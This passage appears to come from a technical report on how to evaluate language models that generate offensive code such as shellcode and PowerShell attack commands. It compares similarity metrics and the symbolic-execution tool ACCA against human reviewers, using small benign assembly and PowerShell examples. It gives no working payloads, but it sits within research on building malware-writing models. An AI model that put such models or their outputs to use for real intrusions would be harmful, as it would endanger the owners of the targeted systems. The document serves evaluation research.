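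In the thesis, Bessa and colleagues plot RedShell's individual scores for Qwen2.5-Coder. The most common scores lie between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.8 and 1.0. The mean of 0.56 falls between these two ranges, so it describes a typical command poorly.

Even the two groups do not correspond neatly to failures and successes. Bessa and colleagues suggest that some low scores come from difficult tasks or a lack of similar training examples, but also that some tasks have several solutions. When a task has several solutions, a low score may be a false fail. Scores above the mean can be misleading too. One example that the thesis presents as highly correct has a score of 0.64, but it decodes text with a different character encoding from the reference. The description does not name an encoding, and text written in one of the two would normally come out garbled in the other, so whether the command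 works depends on the encoding of the text it is given.

Reviewers judged every snippet in the 2022 study by hand, so the scores can be compared directly with correctness. The table shows the mean similarity Liguori and colleagues found for correct and wrong snippets.

| | All snippets | Correct snippets | Wrong snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Python | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

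Correct snippets scored higher on average, but a model that got everything wrong in the way these models did would still have scored 0.60 in assembly and 0.66 in Python. Nearly all the variation that matters in assembly is therefore between 0.60 and 0.96, and in Python the range is only 25 points wide. The overall means also understate the difference in accuracy, since Python's mean is only two points higher than assembly's but its share of correct snippets is six points higher.

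Exact copies account for much of the gap between correct and wrong code. Of the correct snippets, 79% in assembly and 43% in Python were identical to the reference, so they scored 1. To produce the published means, the other correct snippets must have averaged about 0.81 in assembly and 0.84 in Python, which is only about 0.2 higher than wrong code. A similarity score would be most useful for these snippets, since a plain comparison can already recognise an exact copy.

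Liguori and colleagues call edit distance a valuable option for evaluating correct snippets, because its means of 0.96 and 0.91 are close to a reviewer's perfect score of 1. On wrong snippets, which the reviewer scores 0, it is too high by 0.60 and 0.66. An evaluator who does not yet know which snippets are correct is exposed to both errors. Edit distance still gives some information about individual snippets, and for Python it agreed with the reviewers better than any other automatic measure in the study.

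The 2022 means for assembly and Python do not apply to PowerShell, because the languages and tasks differ and PowerShell offers many ways to write the same command. The fine-tuned models' mean of 50% is therefore not evidence that they got almost everything wrong, even though it is lower than the mean for wrong snippets in either assembly or Python. Finding out what 50% means for PowerShell would require judging a sample of the generated commands by hand and comparing the scores of the correct and wrong ones.

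## Other similarity scores, and how well they agree with human judges

Most other similarity scores compare whole tokens, while edit distance compares characters. These token-based scores come from machine translation and text summarisation. A reader can usually follow a sentence with one wrong word, but code with one wrong word often fails.

The simplest score is *exact match*, which is 1 if the output and the reference are identical and 0 otherwise. The others give partial credit for shared *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Suppose the intent is to show the last five lines of log.txt in alphabetical order, and the reference is `Get-Content log.txt -Tail 5 | Sort-Object`. Splitting the reference at spaces gives six tokens, which form five 2-grams, four 3-grams and three 4-grams. A model writes `gc log.txt -Tail 5 | Sort-Object`, which does the same thing because `gc` is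 a short name for `Get-Content`.

### BLEU and its brevity penalty

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is based on *precision*, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

p_n = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the output

An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) explains that this rule prevents repeated n-grams from being over-counted. Without it, an output that just repeated `Sort-Object` six times would have perfect 1-gram precision if the reference contained `Sort-Object` even once.

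BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n-grams of one to four tokens and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The precisions for the `gc` command are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, whose fourth root is 0.76. BLEU-1, BLEU-2 and BLEU-3 work the same way but stop at shorter n-grams.

The brevity penalty is 1, and so has no effect, if the output has at least as many tokens as the reference. For a shorter output it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of tokens in the output and r is the number in the reference. *CFCEval* (2025), a study of security in generated code, describes it as a penalty for overly short candidates. Without the penalty, `Get-Content log.txt -Tail 5` would score 1 even though it doesn't sort the lines, because everything in it also occurs in the reference. The penalty of e^(1 − 6/4) lowers the score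 to 0.61.

BLEU's brevity penalty applies only to outputs shorter than their references, so Bessa and colleagues have it backwards when they write, in their account of RedShell, that BLEU penalises longer ones. Extra text lowers the score by reducing the precisions. If the model adds `-Descending`, which reverses the order of the lines, to the reference command, the brevity penalty stays at 1 and the precisions fall to 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. The score is 0.81, higher than that of the correct `gc` command. RedShell's published scores are probably sound despite this error, because the team computed them with existing code from CodeXGLUE, a Microsoft collection of programming benchmarks.

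### ROUGE-L, METEOR and chrF

ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation) adds *recall*, the share of the reference that also occurs in the output. Its numbered versions count n-grams, so ROUGE-4 counts runs of four tokens. ROUGE-L instead finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed:

P = LCS / tokens in the output

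R = LCS / tokens in the reference

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Five tokens of the `gc` command appear in order in the reference, so P, R and F₁ are all 5/6, or 0.83.

METEOR pairs each token of the output with at most one token of the reference. The common version gives recall nine times the weight of precision and then lowers the score if the matching tokens are scattered:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

METEOR = F × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

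A chunk is a run of matching tokens that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The five matches in the `gc` command form a single chunk, so the deduction is tiny and the score is 0.83. The deduction is much larger for the assembly snippet that copies EAX into EDX through the stack. Two of its five tokens match tokens in the reference, which has four counting the comma, and each match is a separate chunk. F is 0.49, and the deduction halves it to 0.24, the value Liguori and colleagues report.

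chrF applies the same idea to characters. It averages precision and recall over character n-grams of one to six characters, usually ignoring spaces, and combines the averages with more weight on recall:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

The `gc` command has a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.67, which give a score of 0.71. Recall is low because the command uses the two-letter `gc` where the reference has the eleven-character `Get-Content`.

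The table compares the `gc` command with an incorrect version from the model, which uses `Measure-Object` instead of `Sort-Object` and so counts the lines rather than sorting them.

| Score | Equivalent command, using `gc` | Wrong command, using `Measure-Object` |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| METEOR | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| chrF | 0.71 | 0.79 |

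Each command differs from the reference by one token at the end or the beginning of the line, so the commands get the same token-based scores. chrF scores the wrong command higher because `Measure-Object` shares its last seven characters, `-Object`, with `Sort-Object`.

BLEU depends heavily on where a difference occurs. If the model replaces `-Tail` with `-Head`, the command takes the first five lines instead of the last five, and BLEU-4 drops to 0 because all three 4-grams contain the changed token. But `-Last` is another name for `-Tail`, so a model that writes `-Last` also gets 0, even though its command is correct.

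Scores also depend on how the evaluator splits the text into tokens. `$n=5` and `$n = 5` are equivalent in PowerShell, but splitting at the spaces gives one token for the first and three for the second, with none in common. *CFCEval* changed its tokeniser because missing spaces could turn a whole line of code into a single token.

### Scores designed for code

Programs share many short sequences of tokens whatever they do. CrystalBLEU therefore removes the k most frequent n-grams in a collection of code before it calculates BLEU. If the pipe symbol were one of those n-grams for PowerShell, it would be dropped from both the matches and the total, and the 1-gram precision of the `gc` command would fall from 5/6 to 4/5.

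A CrystalBLEU score means little unless the evaluator states k and the collection that supplied the frequent n-grams. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which compares models that write driving-simulation scenarios, set k to 500 and cites a recommended range of 100 to 1,000 for Java and C++. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) used 50. *CodeEditor* (Li et al., 2022) took the frequent n-grams from its training data. With only 1,127 PowerShell commands in the collection, a list of 500 would probably include many command names, which are the most informative tokens in a one-line command.

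CrystalBLEU's inventors judged it by *distinguishability*, the ratio of a metric's scores for equivalent pairs of programs to its scores for different pairs. *David vs. Goliath* reports that they found a higher ratio for CrystalBLEU than for BLEU. A higher ratio shows that the metric separates the two groups better on average, but some different pairs can still score higher than some equivalent ones.

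Other scores use the structure of the program. CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts: BLEU, a version of BLEU that gives more weight to the language's keywords, the match between the syntax trees, and the match between the data flows, meaning which values feed into which variables. RUBY compares the programs' dependency graphs if it can build them, then falls back to syntax trees, and finally to tokens. Liguori and colleagues left both scores out of their study because the scores need code that compiles and nobody had implemented them for assembly.

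Comparing syntax trees would not have helped with the commands in the table, because the reference, the `gc` command and the `Measure-Object` command all have trees of the same shape. A comparison that ignored names would give both outputs full marks, and one that included names would penalise both.

### Why a correct instruction can score zero

The assembly instruction `jmp decode`, which continues the program at the label "decode", has only two tokens. It contains no 4-gram for ROUGE-4 to match, so even an exact copy scores 0. The same happens with `add EAX, EBX`, which has three tokens when split at the spaces.

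Longer code can score higher even when it is wrong. One reference in the study by Liguori and colleagues is `xor ECX, ECX` followed by `mul ECX`, which is six tokens counting the line separator. A model wrote `mul EBX` instead of `mul ECX`, which multiplies by a different register. Two of the three 4-grams still matched, so the wrong code scored 0.66.

Such zeros were common. In assembly, 79% of the correct snippets were exact copies of the reference, so a score that gave every exact copy a 1 would have averaged at least 0.79 on correct code, but ROUGE-4 averaged 0.25. In Python, 43% of the correct snippets were exact copies, and ROUGE-4 averaged 0.07.

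BLEU-4 has the same weakness in principle, because the geometric mean is 0 if any of the four precisions is 0. To avoid this, some software replaces zero counts with small positive numbers. BLEU's inventors intended it for whole collections, where the evaluator adds up the matches across all the texts before calculating one score. A correct `jmp decode` then adds to the 1-gram and 2-gram counts without affecting the 3-gram and 4-gram counts.

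### What the reviewers' verdicts showed

The 2022 study used 23 automatic metrics. Fifteen are versions of ROUGE, because Liguori and colleagues counted precision, recall and F₁ separately for ROUGE-1 to ROUGE-4 and ROUGE-L. The others are BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, exact match, METEOR, edit distance and the share of snippets that compile.

The averages varied so widely between metrics that the same Python output could be described as nearly useless or nearly perfect, depending on the metric chosen. For assembly, they ranged from 17% to 87%, with a median of 60%, while the reviewers judged 53% of the snippets correct. For Python, they ranged from 5% to 91%, with a median of 45%, while the reviewers judged 59% correct.

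The team measured how well each metric agreed with the reviewers on individual snippets by computing *Pearson's r*. It is 1 if the score rises in a perfect straight line with the verdict and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The table gives r for Seq2Seq, the older translation network, and then for CodeBERT.

| Metric | Assembly: average (reviewers 0.53) | Assembly: r | Python: average (reviewers 0.59) | Python: r |
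|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.41 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.54 |
| Edit distance | 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L (F₁) | 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.49 |
| METEOR | 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.55 |
| ROUGE-2 (F₁) | 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
| Compiles | 0.87 | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.36 / 0.38 |
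| BLEU-4 | 0.57 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| ROUGE-4 (F₁) | 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.10 |

Exact match agreed best with human judges in assembly, and edit distance agreed best in Python. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 agreed worst in both languages, below even the compilation check, which takes no account of the intent. The same metrics came first under Kendall's τ, which uses only the order of the scores.

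The square of r is the share of the variation in the verdicts that a linear fit to the scores explains. This share is about two thirds for exact match in assembly and about a third for edit distance in Python, so even the best metric for Python leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Exact match either accepts or rejects a snippet, so its errors are easy to count. In this study, it accepted no wrong snippets, but it rejected some correct ones. Per 100 assembly snippets, it accepted about 42 of the 53 correct ones and rejected the other 11. Per 100 Python snippets, it accepted about 25 of the 59 correct ones and rejected the other 34. A model's exact-match rate is therefore a conservative estimate of its accuracy, as long as the references are sound.

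Edit distance has only a small lead in Python. With about 1,550 snippets per model, the standard error of r is roughly 0.02. Edit distance leads ROUGE-L by three or four times that, but for CodeBERT its r of 0.57 is barely above METEOR's 0.55 and exact match's 0.54.

Liguori and colleagues attribute edit distance's lead to the many hexadecimal values in Python attack code. They argue that one wrong character makes the whole token different for ROUGE, while edit distance penalises it only slightly. But a wrong digit in such a value usually makes the code wrong, so the code should score low. A more likely reason is that edit distance is lenient towards harmless differences. When a model wrote `for bytes in encoder:` and the reference had `byte`, edit distance gave 0.95 and ROUGE-4 gave 0.

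### When the averages agree by accident

The team also measured each metric's *offset*, the gap between its average and the reviewers' average. The offset can be small even when a metric misjudges individual snippets, because scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. For assembly, ROUGE-2 had an offset of zero, since both averages were 0.53. But it averaged 0.74 on correct snippets, which was 0.26 too low, and 0.28 on wrong ones, which was 0.28 too high. Slightly more than half of the snippets were correct, so the errors cancelled out. BLEU-1 in Python had an offset of 0.01, but it averaged 0.69 on correct snippets and 0.44 on wrong ones.

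A metric that gave every assembly snippet a score of 0.53 would also have an offset of zero, but it would be useless for telling good snippets from bad ones.

The match also depends on how good the model is. ROUGE-2 looked accurate in this study because about half of the assembly snippets were correct. If a better model got 90% of them right, and ROUGE-2 still averaged 0.74 on correct snippets and 0.28 on wrong ones, the overall ROUGE-2 average would be 0.69, or 21 points too low. For a model that got 10% right, it would be 0.33, or 23 points too high.

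BLEU-4 has an average of 0.57 in assembly and an r of only 0.22 or 0.23 with human judgments, but these figures cannot describe the same set of scores. Its averages of 0.81 on correct snippets and 0.39 on wrong ones would imply an r of at least 0.4, because scores between 0 and 1 cannot vary enough to bring r any lower with so large a gap. A mix of 53% correct and 47% wrong snippets would also give an overall average of 0.61, not 0.57. The averages were probably calculated from matches added up over the whole collection, and the correlations from separate scores for each snippet, where short instructions score zero or close to it. The low correlation is still a good reason not to use BLEU-4 on single snippets, but it is weaker evidence against BLEU-4 calculated over a whole test set.

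### Evidence from ordinary code

In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) asked how large a difference in score must be to show that one model is better than another. They compared six metrics (BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, chrF, CodeBLEU and RUBY) with human grades on two collections of ordinary Python. One contains short answers to questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and the other contains classes that describe cards in the game Hearthstone.

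When two models' scores on the short answers differed by less than five points out of 100, no metric could determine with 95% certainty which model people preferred. For the Hearthstone classes, which all follow much the same pattern, a two-point difference was enough. One-line attack commands are more like the short answers than the Hearthstone classes.

A five-point difference in score can correspond to a large difference in accuracy. In the 2022 attack-code study, ROUGE-L averaged 0.74 on correct Python snippets and 0.46 on wrong ones. If those averages stayed the same, ten more correct snippets per 100 would raise the score by only 2.8 points, and a five-point rise would require about 18 more correct snippets per 100, rather than ten. A smaller improvement in accuracy could be real and useful but too small to establish with the score.

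The best metric also varied between the studies. Evtikhiev and colleagues recommend chrF over BLEU and CodeBLEU, and ROUGE-L was also among the best on their data. Liguori and colleagues did not test chrF. They note that METEOR did best in Takaichi and colleagues' study of Python written from software requirements, and they attribute the differences to the short, arithmetic-heavy style of attack code. This explanation may be right, but the studies also used different models.

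Pianese and colleagues chose chrF, METEOR and CrystalBLEU to score their PowerShell malware. They argue that chrF captures small differences between characters, METEOR captures the overlap of whole words, and CrystalBLEU filters out routine phrases. They say that Evtikhiev and colleagues recommended two of these metrics, but that study recommended only chrF of the three. They also cite it as evidence that BLEU and edit distance barely correlate with functional correctness, but it compared scores with human grades, and edit distance was not one of its six metrics.

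At full numerical precision, DeepSeek-Coder scored highest on all three metrics. Pianese and colleagues take this consistency as support for the result, but the metrics all compare the same output with the same references. If DeepSeek-Coder had only learned the references' style better than the other models, it would probably still have scored highest on all three. Among the compressed models, Yi-Coder led DeepSeek-Coder by one point on CrystalBLEU, which is too small a gap to support a ranking under either threshold for ordinary code.

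### Problems with the reference

All these scores treat the reference as the right answer, and the attack-code datasets provide only one reference per intent. The `gc` command loses points for this reason alone. BLEU and several related scores accept multiple references and count an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of them, so adding the `gc` version as a second reference would raise its score to 1. But experts would have to write the alternatives, and nobody could list them all for a 200-line script. Replacing all the short command names with their full names before scoring takes less work, but it would help only with cases like `gc`, not with code that uses a different method.

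References also become outdated. `Get-WmiObject Win32_OperatingSystem` shows which version of Windows a computer runs, but PowerShell 7 no longer includes `Get-WmiObject`. If the reference is this old command, a model that writes the modern `Get-CimInstance Win32_OperatingSystem` gets 0 for exact match and 0.5 for ROUGE-L, while a model that writes the old command gets full marks for code that fails on PowerShell 7.

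RedShell had this problem. Bessa and colleagues tried its commands in a simulated attack, found outdated web addresses and arguments, and suggested training on newer samples. A similarity score would not have revealed these outdated details if the references were just as old.

Some references were faulty, including one that starts a password viewer instead of DirLister and three with parse errors. Such a reference can reverse the ranking of two closely matched models, because a model scores higher for repeating the fault than for avoiding it.

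### Learning the dataset's house style

All of these studies take their training and test examples from the same collections. Bessa and colleagues split theirs at random, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. Pianese and colleagues held back 15% of their malware scripts and 10% of the one-line commands. The model did not train on the test pairs, but the training data may include very similar examples produced by the same authors and tools.

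The overlap can include the code itself. The assembly dataset has 3,715 pairs but only 2,542 different snippets, so almost a third of the pairs repeat code from another pair under a different description. In Python the share is about a tenth. Unless the researchers kept repeated snippets on the same side of the split, many assembly references in the test set also appeared in training. Assembly programs naturally reuse the same short instructions, but this repetition makes exact matches easier to achieve, which may partly explain why exact match did so well there.

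PSStrikes contains fewer duplicates, and almost 98% of its snippets are unique. Pianese and colleagues also removed scripts that differed only in details such as a web address. They say the risk that the models saw the data during their original training is mathematically negligible, because they deobfuscated the malware and wrote new descriptions. This argument is weaker for the 113 one-line commands, which make up almost half of the test set. Many of these were already readable in public code collections and wikis, so the original training data may well have included them.

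Even without copies, a fine-tuned model gets higher similarity scores by learning a collection's style, such as short command names, a certain order of options or a usual way of downloading a file. A general chat model that hasn't been trained on the collection may write `Get-Content` where the reference code uses `gc`, which lowers its score.

This affects RedShell's comparison with commercial models. Bessa and colleagues report that their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder scored higher than ChatGPT 3.5 and DeepSeekChat-V3 on every similarity metric. They conclude that it produces better code for the task, but some of the lead may come from familiarity with the style. An evaluator could reduce this advantage by showing the commercial models a few examples from the training data, or by holding out one source, such as Atomic Red Team, for testing.

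The style effect also makes RedShell's results with doubled training data hard to interpret. The largest gains were in BLEU-4 and exact match, and Bessa and colleagues interpret these gains as better precision and knowledge of the field. Both scores reward long stretches of identical text, so closer imitation of the reference code would produce the same pattern.

### The case for using the scores anyway

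Researchers still use similarity scores mainly because they don't require human review. A score takes almost no time to compute, and evaluators can reuse the references once experts have written or collected them.

Like a parse check, a similarity score is safe to compute because nobody has to run the attack. A team can score thousands of outputs on an ordinary computer and run only the few that deserve a closer look.

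The scores are repeatable only if the team keeps the software and its settings the same. Liguori and colleagues computed BLEU with the Natural Language Toolkit, a Python library, and Bessa and colleagues used the CodeXGLUE code. Two programs can differ in how they split the same text or treat missing 4-grams, so a small difference between published BLEU scores may come from the software. The model's output can also vary. Bessa and colleagues averaged three runs for this reason, and Pianese and colleagues set their models to choose the most probable token at every step.

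Comparing versions of one model is often presented as the safest use of similarity scores, since every version faces the same intents and the same imperfect references. This works best when the versions should write code in the same style. For example, when Pianese and colleagues compressed their models, all three similarity scores fell, with DeepSeek-Coder's falling by more than ten percent. Compression doesn't teach a model a new style, so such a drop suggests that the code got worse, though it doesn't show how many scripts stopped working.

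A comparison before and after fine-tuning is less reliable, because part of the rise in score may come from the model learning the house style. Reviewing samples from both versions by hand would show whether the share of correct code also rose.

Many researchers no longer rely on similarity scores to evaluate ordinary code. According to *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024), most evaluations since the study by Evtikhiev and colleagues have run tests to see whether the code works. Liguori and colleagues likewise think that a simple metric, even a clever one, is often insufficient for attack code, and they call for automatic methods that analyse what the code does.

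## Symbolic execution: checking whether two snippets do the same thing

*Symbolic execution* works out what a program does for every possible input at once. A simulator steps through the program using a symbol for each unknown value, as in algebra, and records what the instructions do to the symbols. At the end, each register (a storage slot in the processor) contains a formula. Two snippets that start from the same symbols and end with the same formulas do the same thing, even if their text is very different.

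### The register-copy pair

Copying EAX into EDX directly and copying it through the stack are equivalent, but their edit-distance score is only 0.31. Let EAX start with the unknown value a and EDX with d, and let s be the stack pointer, the address of the top of the stack.

| After this instruction | EAX | EDX | Stack pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | d | s |
| Reference: `mov edx, eax` | a | a | s |
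| Generated, line 1: `push eax` | a | d | s − 4 |
| Generated, line 2: `pop edx` | a | a | s |

`push` moves the stack pointer down four bytes and stores the value a there. `pop` copies a into EDX and moves the pointer back. Both versions end with a, a and s for all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a.

The method also detects the mistake that scored 0.96 on edit distance, where the model put 5 in BL instead of DL. EDX ends up holding 5 in the reference code but 0 in the generated code.

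A test with actual values can miss a difference between two snippets. If EAX contains 0, the instruction `xor edx, edx`, which clears EDX, gives the same result as copying EAX into EDX. Symbolic execution represents the value in EAX as a symbol, `a`, so clearing EDX gives 0 and copying EAX gives `a`.

When a program branches, the simulator follows both paths and records the condition for each, called a *path constraint*. After `cmp eax, ebx` and `je decode`, which jumps if the two registers are equal, one path has the constraint a = b and the other a ≠ b. A *constraint solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, can rule out impossible paths. It can also check whether two formulas that look different, such as a + a and 2a, ever give different results.

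Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *EquiBench* that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. According to *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016), exhaustive symbolic execution is unlikely to scale beyond small applications. But it can easily handle assembly snippets of a few instructions.

### How ACCA reaches a verdict

Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues (2023), in *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts*, applied the technique to generated shellcode. Their tool, ACCA (Assembly Code Correctness Assessment), works in five steps:

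1. It compares the generated text with the reference. If they are identical, the snippet passes and the check ends.
2. It adds a start and an exit to the snippet to make a complete program, and passes this to the assembler NASM. If the code jumps to a label that it does not define, ACCA adds a stand-in label that leads to the exit. Any other assembly error fails the snippet, but warnings do not.
3. It does the same with the reference and simulates both programs with angr, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs. Both start with the same symbols in their registers and flags. Flags are single bits in which the processor notes facts about recent results, such as whether one was zero.
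4. It collects the final state of every path, made up of the registers, the flags, the values on the stack and the path constraints.
5. The snippet passes if each final state of one program has a counterpart in the other. It fails if the states do not match or if the simulation exceeds 100 steps.

The stand-in labels let ACCA handle fragments that a plain parse check would reject. Cotroneo and colleagues call the result semantic correctness, but ACCA never uses the intent. It checks whether the code behaves like the reference (level 3) without running any attack code.

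### Agreement with reviewers

The test covered 590 intents and five models: Seq2Seq, CodeBERT, CodeT5+, PLBart (a model trained on Java and Python) and ChatGPT 3.5. The models produced 2,950 snippets, but only 1,369 distinct snippet-reference pairs. Three reviewers judged every snippet independently and then resolved their disagreements.

ACCA agreed with the reviewers on about 93% of the snippets. It accepted 65% of them, while the reviewers accepted 71%. In about 99% of the disagreements, ACCA rejected a snippet that the reviewers accepted. A pass from ACCA is therefore close to conclusive, but nearly one in five of the snippets it rejected was correct.

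The 93% includes many easy cases. The published averages make it possible to separate them, assuming that the reviewers accepted every exact copy.

| Per 100 snippets | Number | Correct according to reviewers | Correct according to ACCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Different, but assembles | 45 | 24 | 18 |
| Does not assemble | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the snippets in the middle row need symbolic execution. In that row, ACCA found about three quarters of the correct snippets, and its verdicts matched the reviewers' on roughly 85% of all snippets. That still improves on exact match, which finds none of those 24.

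The next table gives each automatic judge's correlation with the reviewers (r) and its offset from their average, as means over the five models.

| Measure | r | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| ACCA | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Edit distance | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, given the reference | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Exact match | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Compiles | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, given the intent | 0.34 | 0.12 |

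ACCA had the highest r for every model. Its offset was only slightly better than edit distance's, but edit distance's average offset benefits from errors that cancel out. Exact match, the best measure for assembly in the 2022 study, did worse than edit distance here, probably in part because only about two thirds of the correct snippets were exact copies, compared with 79% in 2022.

ChatGPT judged code much better when it had a reference to compare it with than when it had only the intent. When it judged its own code against the intent, r was just 0.07. Judging equivalence has also been difficult for newer models. Li and colleagues gave 17 models pairs of programs, including 400 pairs in assembly, and asked whether each pair was equivalent. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to label equivalent programs as different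 when one had been heavily restructured. Stronger models have appeared since and may score higher.

ACCA took 0.20 seconds per snippet on average, or 0.43 seconds when it had to run the simulation. The similarity scores took about 0.004 seconds per snippet, and a reviewer took about 20 seconds. For all 2,950 snippets, that comes to about ten minutes for ACCA and more than 16 hours for one reviewer.

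### False fails: leftovers and loops

Many of ACCA's false fails come from side effects that the intent does not mention. One intent is to push zero onto the stack. The reference clears EDX to do this, while the model's code clears EAX, so the final registers differ. Another intent is to save EAX in ESI. The reference copies the value, but the model's code uses `xchg esi, eax`, which swaps the two registers. Even `inc eax` and `add eax, 1` do not match, because only `add` changes the carry flag.

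Whether these differences matter depends on the code that follows. If a later instruction needs the old value of EAX, the swap breaks the program. ACCA is therefore suitably strict for an evaluator who wants to replace the reference with the snippet, but too strict for one who only wants to know whether the snippet does what the intent describes.

*EquiBench* handles this by naming the output registers for each assembly pair and ignoring the rest. The same rule would let ACCA accept the cleared EAX, but someone would have to list the output registers for every reference snippet. ACCA would also then accept the swap in cases where the lost value matters.

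Loops and branches cause a different problem, *path explosion*. Each new branch can double the number of paths, so 20 independent branches can produce over a million. ACCA's limit of 100 steps restricts this growth, but it also causes a correct decoder that loops over 200 bytes to fail unless it is an exact copy. Only 16 of the 2,950 snippets exceeded the limit, because nearly all were short.

One published example looks like a false fail of this kind. The reference jumps to `do_inject` if a register contains 2 and otherwise to `while`. The model's code tests for the opposite condition and swaps the two jumps, which has the same effect. ACCA rejected it after 24 seconds. Cotroneo and colleagues list it only as a slow case and don't mention that the two versions are equivalent. They count 17 such slow cases, close to the number that exceeded the step limit, so the limit is a plausible cause.

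### False passes: what the final state leaves out

The reviewers found very few false passes, but one is hard to reconcile with ACCA's rules. The reference uses `loop l1`, which subtracts 1 from ECX and jumps only if the result is not zero. The model wrote `dec ecx` and `jmp l1`, which always jumps. Cotroneo and colleagues explain that the counter was not zero in the simulation, so both versions jumped. But ECX had just been loaded from the stack, and if its value had been unknown, `loop` would have produced two paths. `dec` also changes flags that `loop` leaves alone, so comparing the flags should also have revealed the error.

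The stand-in labels can also hide errors. They all lead to the same exit, so under the published description `jmp decode` and `jmp encode` end in the same state. After the same comparison, `je decode` and `jne decode` also end in the same pair of states, although they jump under opposite conditions. Wrong labels may be rare in practice because the names are restored from the intent after the model has written its code.

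The listed state also omits memory outside the stack. If ACCA compares only the listed state, it cannot distinguish `mov [esi], al` from `mov [esi], bl`, which store different values at the same address. Shellcode decoders rely heavily on such writes.

An empty snippet changes nothing, so it could pass against any reference whose effects are outside the recorded state, such as a lone `jmp decode`. ACCA's code is public, so an evaluator could measure how often this happens by submitting an empty snippet for every reference.

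Code that repeats a mistake in the reference scores well under ACCA, as it does under the similarity metrics. Cotroneo and colleagues assume the references are right, and argue that doubting them would mean doubting the training data too.

### Why the method does not carry over to PowerShell

Shellcode eventually makes a *system call*, which is a request for the operating system to do something, such as start a program. On 32-bit Linux, it first puts the service's number and arguments in registers. The simulator can track everything up to the call, but the call runs code outside the snippet, so the simulator needs a model of what the operating system might do. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* notes that evaluating every possible outcome may be unfeasible. This often matters little for a short snippet, because two versions that make the same call with the same arguments in the same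 situation request the same action.

In PowerShell, almost every command depends on the operating system. `Set-Content date.txt (Get-Date)` reads the clock and writes a file. Its result is the content of date.txt, so the processor's registers are not useful for checking whether the command worked. To compare it with `Get-Date > date.txt`, a simulator would need models of the file system, the clock and PowerShell's own commands, including the different ways they format a date. It would need more models for scripts that use the network or the Windows registry.

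*Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) explains that each path also needs its own consistent version of this environment. If a script checks whether a file exists, the file has to exist for all later commands on one path and be absent on the other. With 200-line scripts, the number of versions could grow very quickly. Cotroneo and colleagues say they want to support Python next. For PowerShell, evaluators run the code in a virtual machine and compare what the system records.

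### Nine models on real shellcode

*Reading between the Lines* (Improta, Liguori and colleagues, 2026), largely from the same Naples group, used ACCA alongside five similarity scores. Its 2,167 pairs of description and code come from 20 real shellcodes and 510 multi-line snippets. Many descriptions are deliberately vague, such as "store the result" without a register name. The study tested whether models did better when also given the one or two preceding descriptions, and whether unrelated descriptions made them do worse.

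Six of the nine models were small and fine-tuned for the task. The other three, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and StableCode, received only instructions, with or without four examples. The team decided against tests that run the code because the right result depends on the processor, the initial registers and the side effects of each instruction. They also thought that running malicious code to collect traces was unsafe and often infeasible.

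The table shows some of the results in percent, with the three instruction-only models represented by Qwen2.5-Coder without examples.

| Model and extra context | Exact match | Edit distance | METEOR | ACCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, none | 59.35 | 81.68 | 74.87 | 59.35 |
| CodeBERT, none | 45.99 | 77.30 | 67.41 | 45.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, none | 32.06 | 68.29 | 58.46 | 32.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, one unrelated description | 5.34 | 39.45 | 52.63 | 5.43 |
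| CodeGen, none | 30.92 | 60.97 | 52.72 | 31.03 |
| CodeGen, one unrelated description | 61.83 | 81.74 | 67.92 | 58.20 |

ACCA's scores stay close to exact match, while edit distance and METEOR are far higher. The widest gap appears when Qwen2.5-Coder is given an unrelated description. Its ACCA score drops from 32% to 5%, but METEOR falls by only six points, probably because the model translated the unrelated description as well. If the output contains the whole reference and an equal amount of extra code, exact match is 0 and edit distance is about 0.5, but METEOR is still about 0.9 because it gives recall much more weight than precision.

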